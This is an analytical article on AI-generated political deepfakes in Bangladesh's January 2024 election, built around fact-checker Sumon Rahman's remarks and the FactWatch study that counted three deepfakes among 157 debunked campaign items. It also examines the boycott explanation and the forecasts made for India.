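# Sumon Rahman on AI deepfakes in Bangladesh's January 2024 election

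## The January 2024 election and the AI videos that circulated

Sumon Rahman is a Bangladeshi media scholar and the founding editor of FactWatch, a fact-checking organisation. After Bangladesh's national election of 7 January 2024, he told the press that few political deepfakes had appeared during the campaign. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Rahman attributed the small number to the opposition's boycott, which had left the contest without momentum, and warned that such videos were hard to debunk and could do serious harm. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, published his remarks in the week after the election.

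Going into the election, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina and her party, the Awami League, had governed Bangladesh since 2009. Their one serious rival was the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), whose leader, Tarique Rahman, lived in exile. In *Deepfakes for $24 a month*, a Financial Times investigation from December 2023, Benjamin Parkin reported that thousands of opposition leaders and activists had been arrested before the vote and that the United States had publicly pressed for a fair one. The BNP refused to take part. According to The Diplomat's *Deep Fakes and Disinformation in Bangladesh* (2023), the party believed that no election under Hasina could be free and fair. The article also called the 2014 and 2018 elections controversial.

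With the BNP out of the race, Awami League candidates ran mainly against small parties and independents, many of them Awami League members. In some seats the party stood aside for an ally, the Jatiya Party. Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* reported two years later that Bangladeshis had come to call the election a "dummy vote". The Election Commission put turnout at just over 41%. The Awami League and its allies won almost every seat, according to Prothom Alo's *Facebook removes accounts linked to Awami League*, and Hasina began a fourth straight term.

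Pro-government disinformation was routine before anyone used AI to produce it. In December 2018 Facebook took down nine pages and six accounts that imitated news outlets, and linked them to people associated with the government. In September 2023 the news agency AFP traced more than 700 articles, most of them praising government policy, to 35 invented experts. The Diplomat found this effort puzzling because the election result was not in doubt. One explanation, from its anonymous sources, was that government agencies, friendly journalists and young technology entrepreneurs had turned disinformation into a source of income. The other was a quarrel with Washington, which had imposed sanctions in 2021 on officers of the Rapid Action Battalion, a Bangladeshi police unit.

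### Sumon Rahman and FactWatch

Sumon Rahman is a professor of media studies and journalism at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh (ULAB), a poet and a writer, according to The Business Standard's *Ulab’s FactWatch recognised as Bangladesh’s first data verifying organisation*. FactWatch started at the university on 1 November 2017 with a year of funding from the American Center in Dhaka. Bytes for All's *On online misinformation, disinformation and hate content* describes it as a student project that Rahman led from the beginning. ULAB's Centre for Critical and Qualitative Studies now runs it.

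FactWatch was the first Bangladeshi organisation to join the International Fact-Checking Network, an affiliate of the Poynter Institute in the United States that assesses fact-checkers against a code on non-partisanship and openness about sources. In *FactWatch*, Dinah Fariya (2022) reviewed the organisation for the network and found that it complied with the code. FactWatch's application listed a core team of nine and at least 40 articles a month since June 2021. Since May 2021 it has also been a paid fact-checking partner of Facebook, whose owner, Meta, also provides training. The partnership gives Sumon Rahman a good view of what circulates on Facebook, where most of the 2024 clips appeared, but it also means that a company with a stake in the subject helps to fund FactWatch.

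### How such clips are made

The cheapest way to produce a political video with AI is to use an AI avatar, a synthetic presenter that reads out a script the customer types into a commercial tool. The company behind the tool films an actor and builds a digital model from the footage. The customer picks a presenter from a menu, and software turns the script into speech and animates the presenter's face and mouth to match. The customer needs no camera, studio or footage of a politician. The result is often not strictly a deepfake, because it does not impersonate a particular person. Instead, viewers mistake an invented news programme for a real one.

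A lip-sync deepfake alters footage of a real person so that they appear to say something else. The maker adds a new soundtrack, using either a stock synthetic voice or a cloned one, which a model learns from recordings of the speaker. A second program then redraws the lips and jaw, frame by frame, to match the new audio. Much of the video's plausibility comes from the room, clothes and gestures, which stay genuine. BOOM recalled an Indian case from February 2020, in which the politician Manoj Tiwari recorded a message in Hindi and an algorithm trained on his speeches produced versions in English and Haryanvi. Forgers can rework old footage in the same way. *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, found that someone had altered a 2020 clip of Trump so that he seemed to accuse India of breaking a ceasefire.

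Several of the Bangladeshi clips were cruder than this. Their makers used software to animate a single photograph, often from the target's own Facebook page. The software has to generate the blinking and head movements as well as the lip movements, and the result tends to look stiff. A few makers instead used face-swapping, which keeps a performer's body and movements and replaces only the face.

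### The videos, from May 2023 to polling day

Women in the BNP were among the first targets. On 18 May 2023 a Facebook page called Bangla News Point posted a deepfake of Rumin Farhana, a former member of parliament, with a caption dating it to her student days in 2013. A video that appeared on 30 July put the face of Nipun Roy Chowdhury, a member of the BNP's central executive committee, on a scene from a web series. In *Deepfake videos of politicians spreading on Facebook*, Toma traced the original to the Indian actress Sohini Sarkar. Toma works for Dismislab, a Bangladeshi verification and media research platform that documented many of these cases. *Could TikTok hoaxes tip upcoming South Asian elections?*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation report in the Christian Science Monitor, described campaign deepfakes of Farhana in a bikini and Roy in a swimming pool. These may be the same two clips,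 but the descriptions aren't detailed enough to be sure.

Fact-checkers quickly debunked the bikini and swimming-pool fakes, but the fakes kept circulating. Tabasum's *Barrister Rumeen Farhana Falls Victim to Another Deepfake Video*, also for Dismislab, describes a 2024 search of the Bangla News Point page that found three deepfakes of Farhana, only two of which Facebook had flagged. The newest, from after the election, placed her face on a singer's promotional reel. It had drawn more than 3.5 million views and almost twice as many reactions as the singer's own post.

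Rashed Iqbal Khan, acting president of the BNP's student wing, became a target at about the same time as Roy, apparently in August 2023. In the clip, which spread on Facebook, Khan appears to give his age as 47. Official records give his birth year as 1987, which would have made him about 36. Toma found the source image, a photograph Khan had uploaded to Facebook in February, and identified the tool from a logo visible on the video. The logo belonged to D-ID, an Israeli company whose software animates still pictures. The Tech Global Institute, a think tank, told the Financial Times that the purpose was to discredit Khan. D-ID told the paper that it was taking steps to block the user, whom it did not name, for breaching its terms.

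In September 2023, BD Politico, which presented itself as an online news outlet, posted the best-known clip of the campaign, a studio segment, on X. Between shots of rioting, an anchor for "World News" accused American diplomats of interfering in Bangladesh's election and blamed them for political violence. Parkin identified the anchor as "Edward", a stock avatar used in advertising by HeyGen, a Los Angeles company whose subscriptions started at $24 a month. X, BD Politico and HeyGen did not answer the Financial Times's questions. The video targeted a foreign government and would have served the same purpose whether or not the BNP was on the ballot.

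After the election, *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024), Meta's quarterly account of covert influence campaigns, announced the removal of 50 Facebook accounts and 98 pages that had used false identities to praise the government and attack the BNP. About 3.4 million accounts followed at least one of the pages. The report lists two BD Politico web domains, its YouTube channel and its X account among the network's assets elsewhere on the internet. Meta's investigators found links to people associated with the Awami League and with the Center for Research and Information, a non-profit that Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) describes as the party's research wing. The network's operators worked regular shifts and posted noticeably less on Fridays, the weekly holiday in Bangladesh.

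This evidence makes it hard to treat BD Politico as an independent news outlet that happened to share a dubious video, but it does not prove that the party commissioned the "World News" segment, which Meta's report does not discuss. Global Voices found that some of the accounts Meta had removed from Facebook were still active on X under the same names in July 2024, and that X had taken no action against them.

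In early December 2023 a video of Tarique Rahman went viral on Facebook. In it he seems to suggest that the BNP "keep quiet" about Gaza to avoid displeasing the United States. Such a remark could have ruined him in a Muslim-majority country with strong sympathy for the Palestinians. Sumon Rahman's organisation, FactWatch, was among those that exposed the video as fake. The Tech Global Institute and Witness, a media non-profit, both judged it likely to be AI-generated, but Parkin did not name its maker or the tool used. A BNP official, AKM Wahiduzzaman, complained that when the party asked Meta to take down such material, "most of the time they don't bother to reply". Meta removed this video after the Financial Times asked about it.

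The investigation appeared on 14 December, and soon afterwards The Diplomat found that the videos in it had disappeared or become hard to access. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, who runs the research firm Digitally Right, told Parkin that AI disinformation was "still at an experimentation level" and that most false material came from ordinary photo and video editing.

The next case had the opposite political slant. From 5 January 2024, two days before the vote, Facebook users shared a video in which Harun-or-Rashid, head of the Detective Branch of the Dhaka police, appears to call Hasina a liar and tells people to stay away from the polling stations. Rumor Scanner, a Bangladeshi fact-checking group, exposed the video in *Deep Fake Video Claims DB Chief Harunor Rashid Advised Against Going*. Its team ran a frame through a reverse image search and found a photograph on Harun's Facebook page with the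 same clothes and accessories. None of his recent videos matched. The fact-check came out on polling day, according to the date in CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks. Rumor Scanner did not name a tool or maker, or report any action by Facebook. In the video, Harun addresses the prime minister as "my mother", so it may have begun as mockery, but the caption seriously urged a boycott. A month earlier, AFP's fact-check editor in Bangladesh, Qadaruddin Shishir, had told The Diplomat that the government's side dominated political disinformation but that groups close to the opposition produced it too.

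The last two clips targeted candidates who were standing in the election. In separate Facebook videos, Abdullah Nahid Nigar in Gaibandha-1 and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2, both independent women candidates, appeared to withdraw from the race and ask their supporters to back someone else. According to Aman's *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*, Dismislab's overview of the campaign, the maker had animated still photographs and added computer-generated voices. The Begum video spread through a page called Bornil Bogura and the Nahid Nigar video through one called Gaibandha Gazette. The pages had opened on the same day and the two statements were worded very similarly, which points to a single author, but no fact-checker has identified one.

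A false withdrawal could matter in these seats because the Awami League had no candidate in either, and each woman's main rival came from the Jatiya Party. Raso explained in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook* that the Awami League had first nominated someone in Gaibandha-1, then pulled out under a deal with that party. The caption on the Nahid Nigar video fitted the deal. According to the caption, she was stepping down out of respect for the prime minister's decision and asking her voters to support the Jatiya Party's Shamim Haider Patwary. Some commenters believed it and wrote things like "Good initiative taken". The two constituencies had about 720,000 voters between them. Nahid Nigar still won, while Begum lost narrowly.

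Raso, who checked the Nahid Nigar clip for Dismislab, noticed that the lips did not match the words and that the voice was nothing like Nigar's. Denials appeared on Nigar's two real Facebook pages. A page impersonating her had also carried the video, and a screenshot showed it with four likes. By the time The Daily Star published *Deepfake video targeting Gaibandha-1 candidate surfaces on Facebook* (2024) on polling day, the video and the page behind it were unavailable. It is unclear whether Facebook or the page's owner took them down.

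Accounts of the timing differ. BOOM dates both videos to Saturday 6 January, the day before the election. Raso and The Daily Star place the Nahid Nigar video on polling day, and Prothom Alo reports that it went viral that morning. These accounts are compatible if someone posted the clip late on Saturday and most people saw it on Sunday, but none gives a time of posting. Only BOOM gives a precise date for the Begum video.

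Other people faked withdrawals without AI. Aman recorded three more cases, all in the names of independent candidates. Syed Kabir Ahmed Mithu, who was standing elsewhere in Bogura district, said hackers had posted the announcement from his Facebook account, and he went to the police. In Naogaon-5, someone set up a fake account in Dewan Sekar Ahmed Shishan's name and used it to endorse the Awami League candidate. In Chattogram-8, someone altered a photocard, an image carrying a headline in a news outlet's design, to make it look as if the broadcaster DBC News had reported Abdus Salam's withdrawal.

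## Sumon Rahman on detecting deepfakes and the harm they do

In the days after the vote, Sumon Rahman discussed the videos with Decode, the features and investigations section of BOOM.

Rahman said that people are more likely to be influenced by deepfakes because the technology is new to most of them. Fact-checkers then struggle to correct the mistake because of the "untraceable nature" of such videos. Elections make this worse because voters are "heavily driven by confirmation biases". They readily accept whatever fits their beliefs, and a deepfake can reinforce beliefs that are already false. Rahman considered it a "more acute problem" that people are less critical during a campaign, while debunking a deepfake takes extra time and effort. In the worst case, a video could cause violence before fact-checkers had finished their work. Rahman made this last point about India, but the reasoning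 applies equally to Bangladesh.

### Are deepfakes untraceable?

Fact-checkers usually expose a doctored video by finding the footage it came from. Shuvashish Das Ray Dip, a fact-checker at FactWatch, described how the team works in Dhaka Tribune's *The battle against misinformation* (2025). The team runs a picture through a reverse image search such as Google Lens, which looks for earlier copies online. A picture that appeared somewhere else last year cannot show something that happened today. For videos, the team uses InVID, a browser plugin that breaks a clip into still frames for searching.

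This works well against a cheapfake, a misleading item made with ordinary editing, because the original still exists and anyone can compare it with the fake. During India's 2024 election, for example, someone doctored a clip of the home minister, Amit Shah, to make him seem to promise an end to quotas for disadvantaged castes and tribes. Jacob (2024) explained in *2024 Elections Report*, BOOM's review of that campaign, that the original came from a 2023 speech in which Shah promised to scrap a quota for Muslims.

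A fully synthetic video has no original, so a search may find nothing. The fact-checker then has to argue from flaws in the clip or rely on detection software, which estimates whether a model generated the image or sound. FactWatch uses such tools on images, but only for a first impression. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, a former Meta executive who founded the Tech Global Institute, told Parkin in December 2023 that reliable detectors were lacking and that off-the-shelf products did particularly badly with languages other than English. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, a later article by Witness researcher anlen (2025), describes similar failures. Some tools could not analyse a leaked Cambodian recording because they did not support Khmer. Results for a suspected deepfake from Ghana were uncertain, partly because the video was compressed and the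 tools worked poorly on darker skin.

Most of the Bangladeshi clips were only partly synthetic, and fact-checkers could expose them by tracing the genuine material. They found the Facebook photographs used in the videos of Rashed Iqbal Khan and Harun-or-Rashid, and the web series used in the one of Nipun Roy Chowdhury. Dismislab traced the picture in the Nahid Nigar video to the candidate's own Facebook profile, according to The Daily Star. A reporter could trace even the wholly artificial "World News" anchor, because HeyGen used the same avatar in its promotional material. Anyone who makes propaganda with a cheap commercial tool runs this risk, since the stock presenters are public.

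The Tarique Rahman video comes closer to what Sumon Rahman described. Several organisations examined it, but two of them concluded only that it was likely AI-generated. Their agreement is good evidence, but it rests on expert judgement, which a viewer who wants to believe the video can dismiss more easily than a side-by-side comparison with the original.

"Untraceable" might also refer to the people behind a video, which would make the word more accurate. Nobody has publicly identified the maker of the withdrawal videos. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of Digitally Right told Prothom Alo two years later that the accounts and pages that spread disinformation were not difficult to find, but that identifying the people behind them required investigations that fact-checkers could not carry out. Rahman was talking about debunking, though, which fact-checkers can do without knowing who made a video. "Very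 difficult to debunk" was too strong a description of the crude clips of 2023 and early 2024.

### How long a correction takes

Rahman's point about time is better supported. A careful check of a suspected deepfake has several stages, as it does at India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which invites the public to send in suspicious audio and video over WhatsApp. Its head, Raina, explained in *Year of elections* that staff run an item through multiple detection tools if they suspect AI. If at least three tools indicate manipulation, the unit sends the item to outside forensic specialists and waits for their analysis before publishing a report. Audio is harder to judge than video, especially when someone has mixed in music or background noise.

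A fake that appears just before polling day may mislead voters before any of this is finished. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, also pointed out this danger. In Bangladesh the corrections were quick by ordinary standards. A denial of the withdrawal appeared on Nahid Nigar's pages on polling day, and Rumor Scanner exposed the Harun video the same day, two days after people began sharing it. But some people had presumably voted by then. Prateek Waghre, executive director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, told BOOM that he doubted platforms could act quickly enough against clips like these, because detection was still unreliable.

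A correction also does not necessarily stop a fake from spreading. Kiran Garimella, a Rutgers University researcher who studies WhatsApp in India, estimated that fact-checkers had already addressed 40% of the viral content people forwarded on WhatsApp there. In BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation report, he took this as a sign that people might not have known the material was fake.

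Online posts have led to violence in the region before. Dip, quoted in Dhaka Tribune, described a common pattern in Bangladesh in which a message about blasphemy leads to attacks on religious institutions. On 5 November 2024, a Facebook post against ISKCON, a Hindu religious movement, led to a clash in Chattogram that injured seven police officers, The Daily Star reported. The political scientist Gilles Verniers, in Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, linked WhatsApp rumours in India to murders and lynchings. These accounts support Rahman's worry that violence can break out before a fact-check appears. None of them mentions a deepfake, though, so online posts can evidently lead to violence without one.

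### The withdrawal videos and the results

The two false withdrawals are the best cases for checking whether deepfakes affected votes, because each targeted a named candidate in a single constituency just before or during voting. Nahid Nigar won Gaibandha-1 with 66,149 votes to Shamim Haider Patwary's 43,491, according to the Daily Observer's *AL wins 3 seats, Ind 2 in Gaibandha* (2024). Beauty Begum lost Bogura-2 by fewer than 3,000 votes.

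The results do not show that the first video failed or that the second worked. Nigar's margin of 22,658 shows only that the video did not lose her the seat. It could have lost her several thousand votes, or none. In Bogura-2, a fairly small effect would have been enough to change the outcome. Each supporter who switched from Begum to the winner would have moved the margin by two votes, so 1,500 switchers could account for the whole gap. If her supporters had stayed at home instead, it would have taken up to 3,000 of them. The two constituencies averaged about 360,000 voters, so even the larger figure is less than 1% of a typical electorate. The video could therefore have affected the result, but close races also happen without deepfakes. BOOM acknowledged that it might be impossible to establish how the video affected Begum's vote.

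Aman reported that Begum had complained that someone had also opened a fake Facebook account in her name and used it to announce her withdrawal. Any supporters who believed she had left the race could have got the idea from that account without ever seeing the video.

The evidence that people believed the videos is also weak. Prothom Alo wrote that the Nigar video "confused many voters" but gave no figures. Some Facebook users left approving comments, but they may have lived elsewhere or supported a rival all along.

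To measure any effect the video had on the vote, a researcher would need to know how many people in each constituency saw it before voting, which Facebook could estimate from its records. The researcher would then compare results at polling stations where many people had seen it with results at similar stations where few had, ideally using an earlier poll to allow for differences in Begum's support. Researchers could also survey people soon after the vote, asking whether they had heard that she had withdrawn, where they had heard it and what they did next. An experiment in which only some participants watch such a clip could show whether it is convincing, but not how many votes the video changed on 7 January.

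Confirmation bias, which is central to Rahman's argument, does not explain much in these two cases. Nigar's supporters did not want to believe she had given up. A false withdrawal is dangerous because it gives loyal voters a practical reason to change their plans, and it only has to be believable for a day. A video that confirms what partisans already think may make them angrier without changing their vote. Before the 2026 election, Rahman was more specific about the harm in The Business Standard's *Is Bangladesh prepared for AI-generated info wars in upcoming elections?*, predicting lower turnout and an influence on voters' choices.

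### Other views of the danger

Sayeed Al-Zaman, who teaches journalism at Jahangirnagar University near Dhaka, was about as worried as Rahman but less concerned with the quality of the fakes. He told The Christian Science Monitor that even poor deepfakes were misleading people, and that low digital literacy could make them "potent carriers of political propaganda" if someone crafted and used them well. If he is right, better detection tools would help less than Rahman's emphasis on traceability suggests, because people were believing videos that a careful viewer could already recognise as fake.

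Pratik Sinha of Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, doubted that AI made a fake more persuasive. In his experience, people recognise an AI video of a dead leader as propaganda, but are more likely to believe a genuine clip that is mislabelled or lacks context. His remarks do not refute Rahman, because he was speaking about India and about a kind of video that nobody could mistake for a recording. But they suggest that unfamiliar technology can make viewers suspicious as well as credulous.

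Chowdhury, who in December 2023 called AI disinformation in Bangladesh experimental, was mainly concerned about volume. He told Parkin that AI tools would let people produce falsehoods "at a mass scale", and that how much attention a platform gives a country depends on the country's importance as a market. On this view, a single clip matters less than the number of clips that moderators in a neglected market would have to handle.

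Diya mainly feared that politicians would use the mere possibility of deepfakes to discredit genuine evidence. She gave the example of an Indian politician who claimed that a leaked recording, in which he allegedly discussed corruption in his own party, was fake. Fact-checkers rejected his claim. anlen described a later case in Ghana, where a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of himself making controversial promises as a deepfake. The event had a large crowd, several camera angles and a sign-language interpreter, so the video would have been almost impossible to fake.

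Diya's fear follows from the same weakness that worried Rahman. If experts cannot reliably identify fake recordings, they will also have trouble proving that real ones are authentic. This problem can arise even if nobody makes a deepfake, so a low count of deepfakes is no reassurance. Diya also shared Rahman's concern about confirmation bias. In *Political cheap fakes are a blind spot for platforms*, an opinion article written after the election, she argued that altered media could stoke violence even when a platform had labelled it prominently, because of people's existing beliefs and because most of the labels were in English.

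### The forecast for India

Rahman told Decode that India, which was due to hold a general election within months, had a "more grim prospect" than Bangladesh. Rahman said the nature of political participation there, the money involved, communal tensions and caste politics would together make the country "a fertile ground for deepfake production". Rahman expected some of the videos to be home-made and saw a strong possibility that people would outsource others.

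Deceptive deepfakes were much rarer than expected in India's election, held from 19 April to 1 June 2024. Of the 258 election fact-checks that BOOM published from March to May, Jacob counted 12 that involved AI, or just under 5%. Old or unrelated pictures and videos accounted for 111. BOOM classed nine of the 12 as voice clones and three as deepfakes, but a voice clone also makes a real person seem to say something they didn't, so 12 is the fairer figure to compare with Rahman's forecast. Two of the voice clones appeared days before Delhi voted and made Hindi news anchors seem to report opinion polls that put a local candidate ahead.

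Logically Facts (2024), another fact-checking organisation, debunked 224 items between 1 February and 4 June and also found that cheapfakes, edited videos and old footage were the most common. Garimella estimated that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated. Mayank Vatsa's department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur had built a detection tool and expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes, but it processed about 800 to 1,000 in three months.

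These figures could be too low because, as Rahman's own argument implies, fact-checkers cannot count the fakes they fail to recognise. Private WhatsApp groups are also hard to monitor. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit provides a partial check, because it asked the public for material that might be AI-generated. Even so, Raina told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that most of what people sent in was made with simple editing, not AI.

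Vatsa attributed the shortfall to cost. He said most deepfake research had focused on English, and making good fakes in Hindi or other Indian languages took money and dedicated teams. That may be true of video, but BOOM found that cheap voice clones were the preferred AI method, so language was not much of a barrier for audio.

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, offered a different explanation. They interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan, including fact-checkers, journalists and, in India, political consultants and influencers who made such content. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter politicians rather than attack them, because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a company called The Indian Deepfaker, fits this description. He told The Christian Science Monitor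 before the election that he was preparing personalised messages from politicians to party workers, each watermarked as AI-generated.

Rahman was right to expect a lot of political AI content in India, but wrong about its main use. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, published an analysis of 1,536 news articles from the first half of 2024 that identified 62 separate cases of AI use, including both ordinary campaign outreach and deception. Money did attract forgers, but often to fraud. In 2024, BOOM published 14 fact-checks on AI investment scams and 12 on AI falsehoods about the general election. Deceptive deepfakes were scarce even though Indian parties seriously contested that election, so the numbers can stay low without an opposition boycott.

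## The February 2024 study: how many deepfakes, and why so few

On 4 February 2024, a few weeks after the Decode interview, FactWatch published a study of election disinformation. Sumon Rahman led the study with Shuvashish Dip at ULAB's Centre for Critical and Qualitative Studies (CQS), in collaboration with the satirical website Earki. Rahman, Dip and colleagues (2024) counted three deepfakes among 157 false or misleading items from the campaign.

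### How the researchers counted

The researchers worked from fact-check reports, articles in which a fact-checking organisation tests one claim or item and gives a verdict. They gathered 200 of these from FactWatch, AFP, BOOM Bangladesh and Rumor Scanner, all signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network's code. The study period ran from 15 November 2023, when the Election Commission announced the election schedule, to polling day, 7 January 2024. After the researchers removed duplicates, 157 items remained, mainly from Facebook. They sorted these by medium, topic, target, channel and technique.

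Ordinary video made up 71.9% of the items, images 14%, text 12.1% and deepfakes, which were counted separately, 1.9%. Many of the ordinary videos combined unrelated clips under a thumbnail that made the false claim. The most common technique was altering videos or images (43.9%), followed by using clickbait thumbnails (24.5%) and presenting old or unrelated material out of context (18%). Fake quotes, doctored soundtracks and forged party notices accounted for the rest.

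More than 43% of the items targeted government bodies. Many of these falsely claimed that the Election Commission had postponed or cancelled the vote. The Awami League was the target of 24% of the items, and the opposition parties, chiefly the BNP, were the target of almost 22%. About a third of the items defamed a politician or party. Another third concerned intervention by foreign governments, the army or civil society, such as invented news of a military takeover.

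The researchers concluded that the campaign had added nothing new to Bangladeshi disinformation "except for a few amateurish deepfake videos". They were surprised that nobody had invested more in a technology that had become so easy to use.

### The limits of the count

The 1.9% is a share of what fact-checkers wrote about, not of what voters watched. A video with millions of views counts the same as one with a few hundred. Fact-checkers also choose what to examine. They may pick deepfakes for their novelty, which would raise the share, but a convincing fake that nobody recognised would lower it.

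The study includes almost no audio. Supposedly leaked phone calls by politically important people circulated on Facebook, but the researchers left them out because the recordings did not go viral and no fact-checker took them up. The researchers did not say whether anyone had used AI to make the recordings. If someone had, they were audio deepfakes, the kind BOOM found to be most common in India's election a few months later.

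The researchers named deepfakes as one of seven techniques but gave percentages for only six, which add up to 99.9%. The three deepfakes must have been counted in another category, perhaps altered videos, or left out of that part of the analysis. In their discussion, they also called photocards and fake quotes "predominant", although fake quotes accounted for only 7.2%. These slips don't change the count of three deepfakes, but they suggest that the researchers did not apply their categories very strictly. The word "disinformation" is also a little too strong, since a fact-check can show that a post is false without showing that anyone meant to deceive. CQS used the safer phrase "dis- and misinformation" when it announced the study.

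FactWatch supplied part of the data, and its founding editor and one of its senior fact-checkers led the analysis. They knew the material well but were poorly placed to notice what FactWatch had missed. There is no sign that this biased the result, and a fact-checking organisation seems to have more to gain from a high count of deepfakes than from a low one. More seriously, the researchers did not identify the three deepfakes or say how many reports came from each organisation, so outsiders cannot easily check the count.

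### Checking the total against the known videos

A rough check is still possible, because journalists and fact-checkers documented most of the prominent AI videos separately.

| Video | First seen | Within the study's dates? | Checked by one of its four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumin Farhana | 18 May 2023 | No | n/a |
| Nipun Roy Chowdhury | 30 July 2023 | No | n/a |
| Rashed Iqbal Khan | About August 2023 | No | n/a |
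| "World News" anchor | September 2023 | No | n/a |
| Tarique Rahman | Early December 2023 | Yes | FactWatch |
| Harun-or-Rashid | 5 January 2024 | Yes | Rumor Scanner, BOOM |
| Beauty Begum | 6 January 2024 | Yes | BOOM |
| Abdullah Nahid Nigar | 6 or 7 January 2024 | Yes | BOOM |

The "World News" segment came before the period the study covered. It appeared on X, while the study concentrated on Facebook, and it might not have counted as a deepfake because it was an AI avatar clip.

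Four videos fall within the study's dates and sources, one more than the researchers reported. The last two appeared so late that BOOM may have published a fact-check after the cut-off, and Rumor Scanner published its report on the Harun video on the study's final day. The researchers may also have counted the two withdrawal videos as one because the wording was so similar, or they may have missed a video.

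The dataset's 157 debunked items include three deepfakes, or 1.9%. Each deepfake missing from the dataset would add one to both numbers, so one would make the share 4 of 158, or 2.5%, and two would make it 5 of 159, or 3.1%. If those two were already in the dataset but labelled as ordinary video, the total would stay at 157 and the share would be 3.2%. The share would reach 10% only if the researchers had missed 15. The known cases therefore do not change the finding that deepfakes were rare among debunked items. But a single video moves the share by more than half a percentage point, so 1.9% is too imprecise for fine comparisons with other elections.

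Dismislab was not one of the study's four sources, so its own monitoring of the election is a useful check on the study. Aman reported that AI disinformation "was not widespread". He described many forged photocards and recycled pictures, but the only deepfakes he discussed were the two withdrawal videos. His overview has no overall count, but it agrees with the CQS study that there were few deepfakes. Neither supports The Christian Science Monitor's description of social media feeds in Bangladesh and three other countries as "flooded with AI-generated fabrications".

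### The boycott explanation

Sumon Rahman told BOOM that the number was low because there had been little investment in deepfakes, since "the competition lost its momentum after the opposition's boycott".

Rahman and colleagues argue that with the BNP absent, everyone could predict the result, so there was little to gain from winning over voters. Political energy went instead into defaming opponents and warning that Washington or the army would step in, which is why those two topics dominated the false posts. A common tactic was to invent an endorsement from someone powerful, such as the US president or the UN secretary-general. In their account, disinformation faded as the opposition's campaign for a neutral caretaker government lost momentum. They even wrote that, apart from the talk of intervention, no side had shown much interest in influencing public opinion.

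They said the question of causes "might be a little out of scope" and presented the boycott explanation as a reasonable assumption. They had no contested election for comparison and did not interview anyone who made false content.

Two American democracy-promotion organisations, the National Democratic Institute and the International Republican Institute, found some independent support for the idea. They sent four analysts to Bangladesh from 20 December to 1 February to study election violence, which they defined to include online abuse and disinformation. According to their *Joint Technical Assessment Mission (TAM) Final Report* (2024), people the mission consulted described less physical and online violence than in previous elections. The mission attributed this mainly to the lack of nationwide competition between parties and to tighter security. Physical violence occurred mostly in constituencies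 where two candidates were in a close race. If competition encourages violence, it could plausibly encourage deepfakes too.

The withdrawal videos fit this pattern, because both targeted seats that were still contested. But independents stood in 238 of the 300 constituencies, according to NDI/IRI, and fact-checkers documented withdrawal deepfakes in only two. Many of those 238 races were presumably one-sided, but local competition was evidently still not enough to make such videos common.

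### The fight over turnout

Despite the boycott, both sides still had reasons to influence the public. The government needed a respectable turnout to make the election look legitimate, and the BNP wanted people to stay at home. The NDI/IRI mission heard that Awami League supporters had threatened to take away people's welfare benefits if they did not vote, and that BNP supporters had gone door to door pressing people not to vote.

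The same struggle took place online. Aman found forged photocards of The Daily Star, Kalbela and Prothom Alo with invented quotes from the European Union, Joe Biden and the US ambassador praising the election. Other posts falsely claimed that the United Nations and the United States had rejected it and wanted a new one. At least three news portals used old photographs of long queues at polling stations, including one from local elections in 2021, as pictures of the day's voting. Government critics passed off old videos of vote-rigging as new. The Harun deepfake, with its call to stay away from the polls, was also part of this struggle.

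It is therefore hard to accept that nobody was much interested in public opinion. It is easier to defend a narrower version of the boycott explanation, that the BNP's absence removed the incentive to move votes between the two main parties but left both sides with good reasons to deceive people about the election itself.

The timing also fits the explanation poorly. According to NDI/IRI, the BNP had announced at least a year before the vote that it would boycott unless Hasina resigned. The deepfakes of Farhana, Roy and Khan all appeared after that announcement. Their makers may have expected the party to change its mind, or wanted to humiliate these people whether or not they ran for office.

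### The attacks on the BNP

Government supporters kept attacking the BNP despite its boycott, which one would not expect if the boycott had left little to compete for. Franklin and colleagues reported that some of the 98 Facebook pages Meta removed in early 2024 had the BNP's name in their titles and posted material against it. The network accused the party of corruption and blamed it for violence before the election. It was also active on TikTok and Telegram, and spent only about $60 on Facebook advertising. Global Voices noted that TikTok separately removed 2,358 accounts that had promoted what TikTok called pro-party narratives in Bengali, though the company did not say who ran them.

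Tonmoy Ahmed, coordinator of the Awami League's web team, rejected Meta's findings and complained that the company had ignored disinformation from the BNP and its Islamist ally Jamaat. He also asked how his verified X account could have run fake accounts on Facebook, the news agency UNB reported. This does not explain the false news pages Meta described. Ahmed had better evidence when he cited the NDI/IRI mission, which had found that the Awami League and Hasina were more often the targets of offensive posts. But journalists and other media workers had told the mission that the Awami League had the most sophisticated disinformation operation, and probably the largest.

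After Hasina fell from power later in 2024, Dismislab described another pro-government network. In *A coordinated political bot network on Facebook exposed*, Aman, Das and Abrar identified 1,369 accounts that became active just before the election. The accounts posted 474 stock comments a total of 21,221 times, and 86% of the stock comments criticised the BNP. The most frequent was that the party was scared to take part in the election.

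That comment suggests that government supporters, who could not take votes from a party that was not standing, wanted to make its boycott look like cowardice. The accounts were still promising a fair "upcoming" election months after it had taken place, so some of this activity had little to do with competition. It may have been routine paid work, which would fit what The Diplomat's anonymous sources said about disinformation as a source of income. Money may also have motivated some deepfakes. In March 2024, BNP leaders alleged that pro-government platforms were spreading AI-altered speeches by party figures and that someone was using the fakes to collect money from supporters, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used to Extort and Discredit Bangladeshi Political Leaders* (2024).

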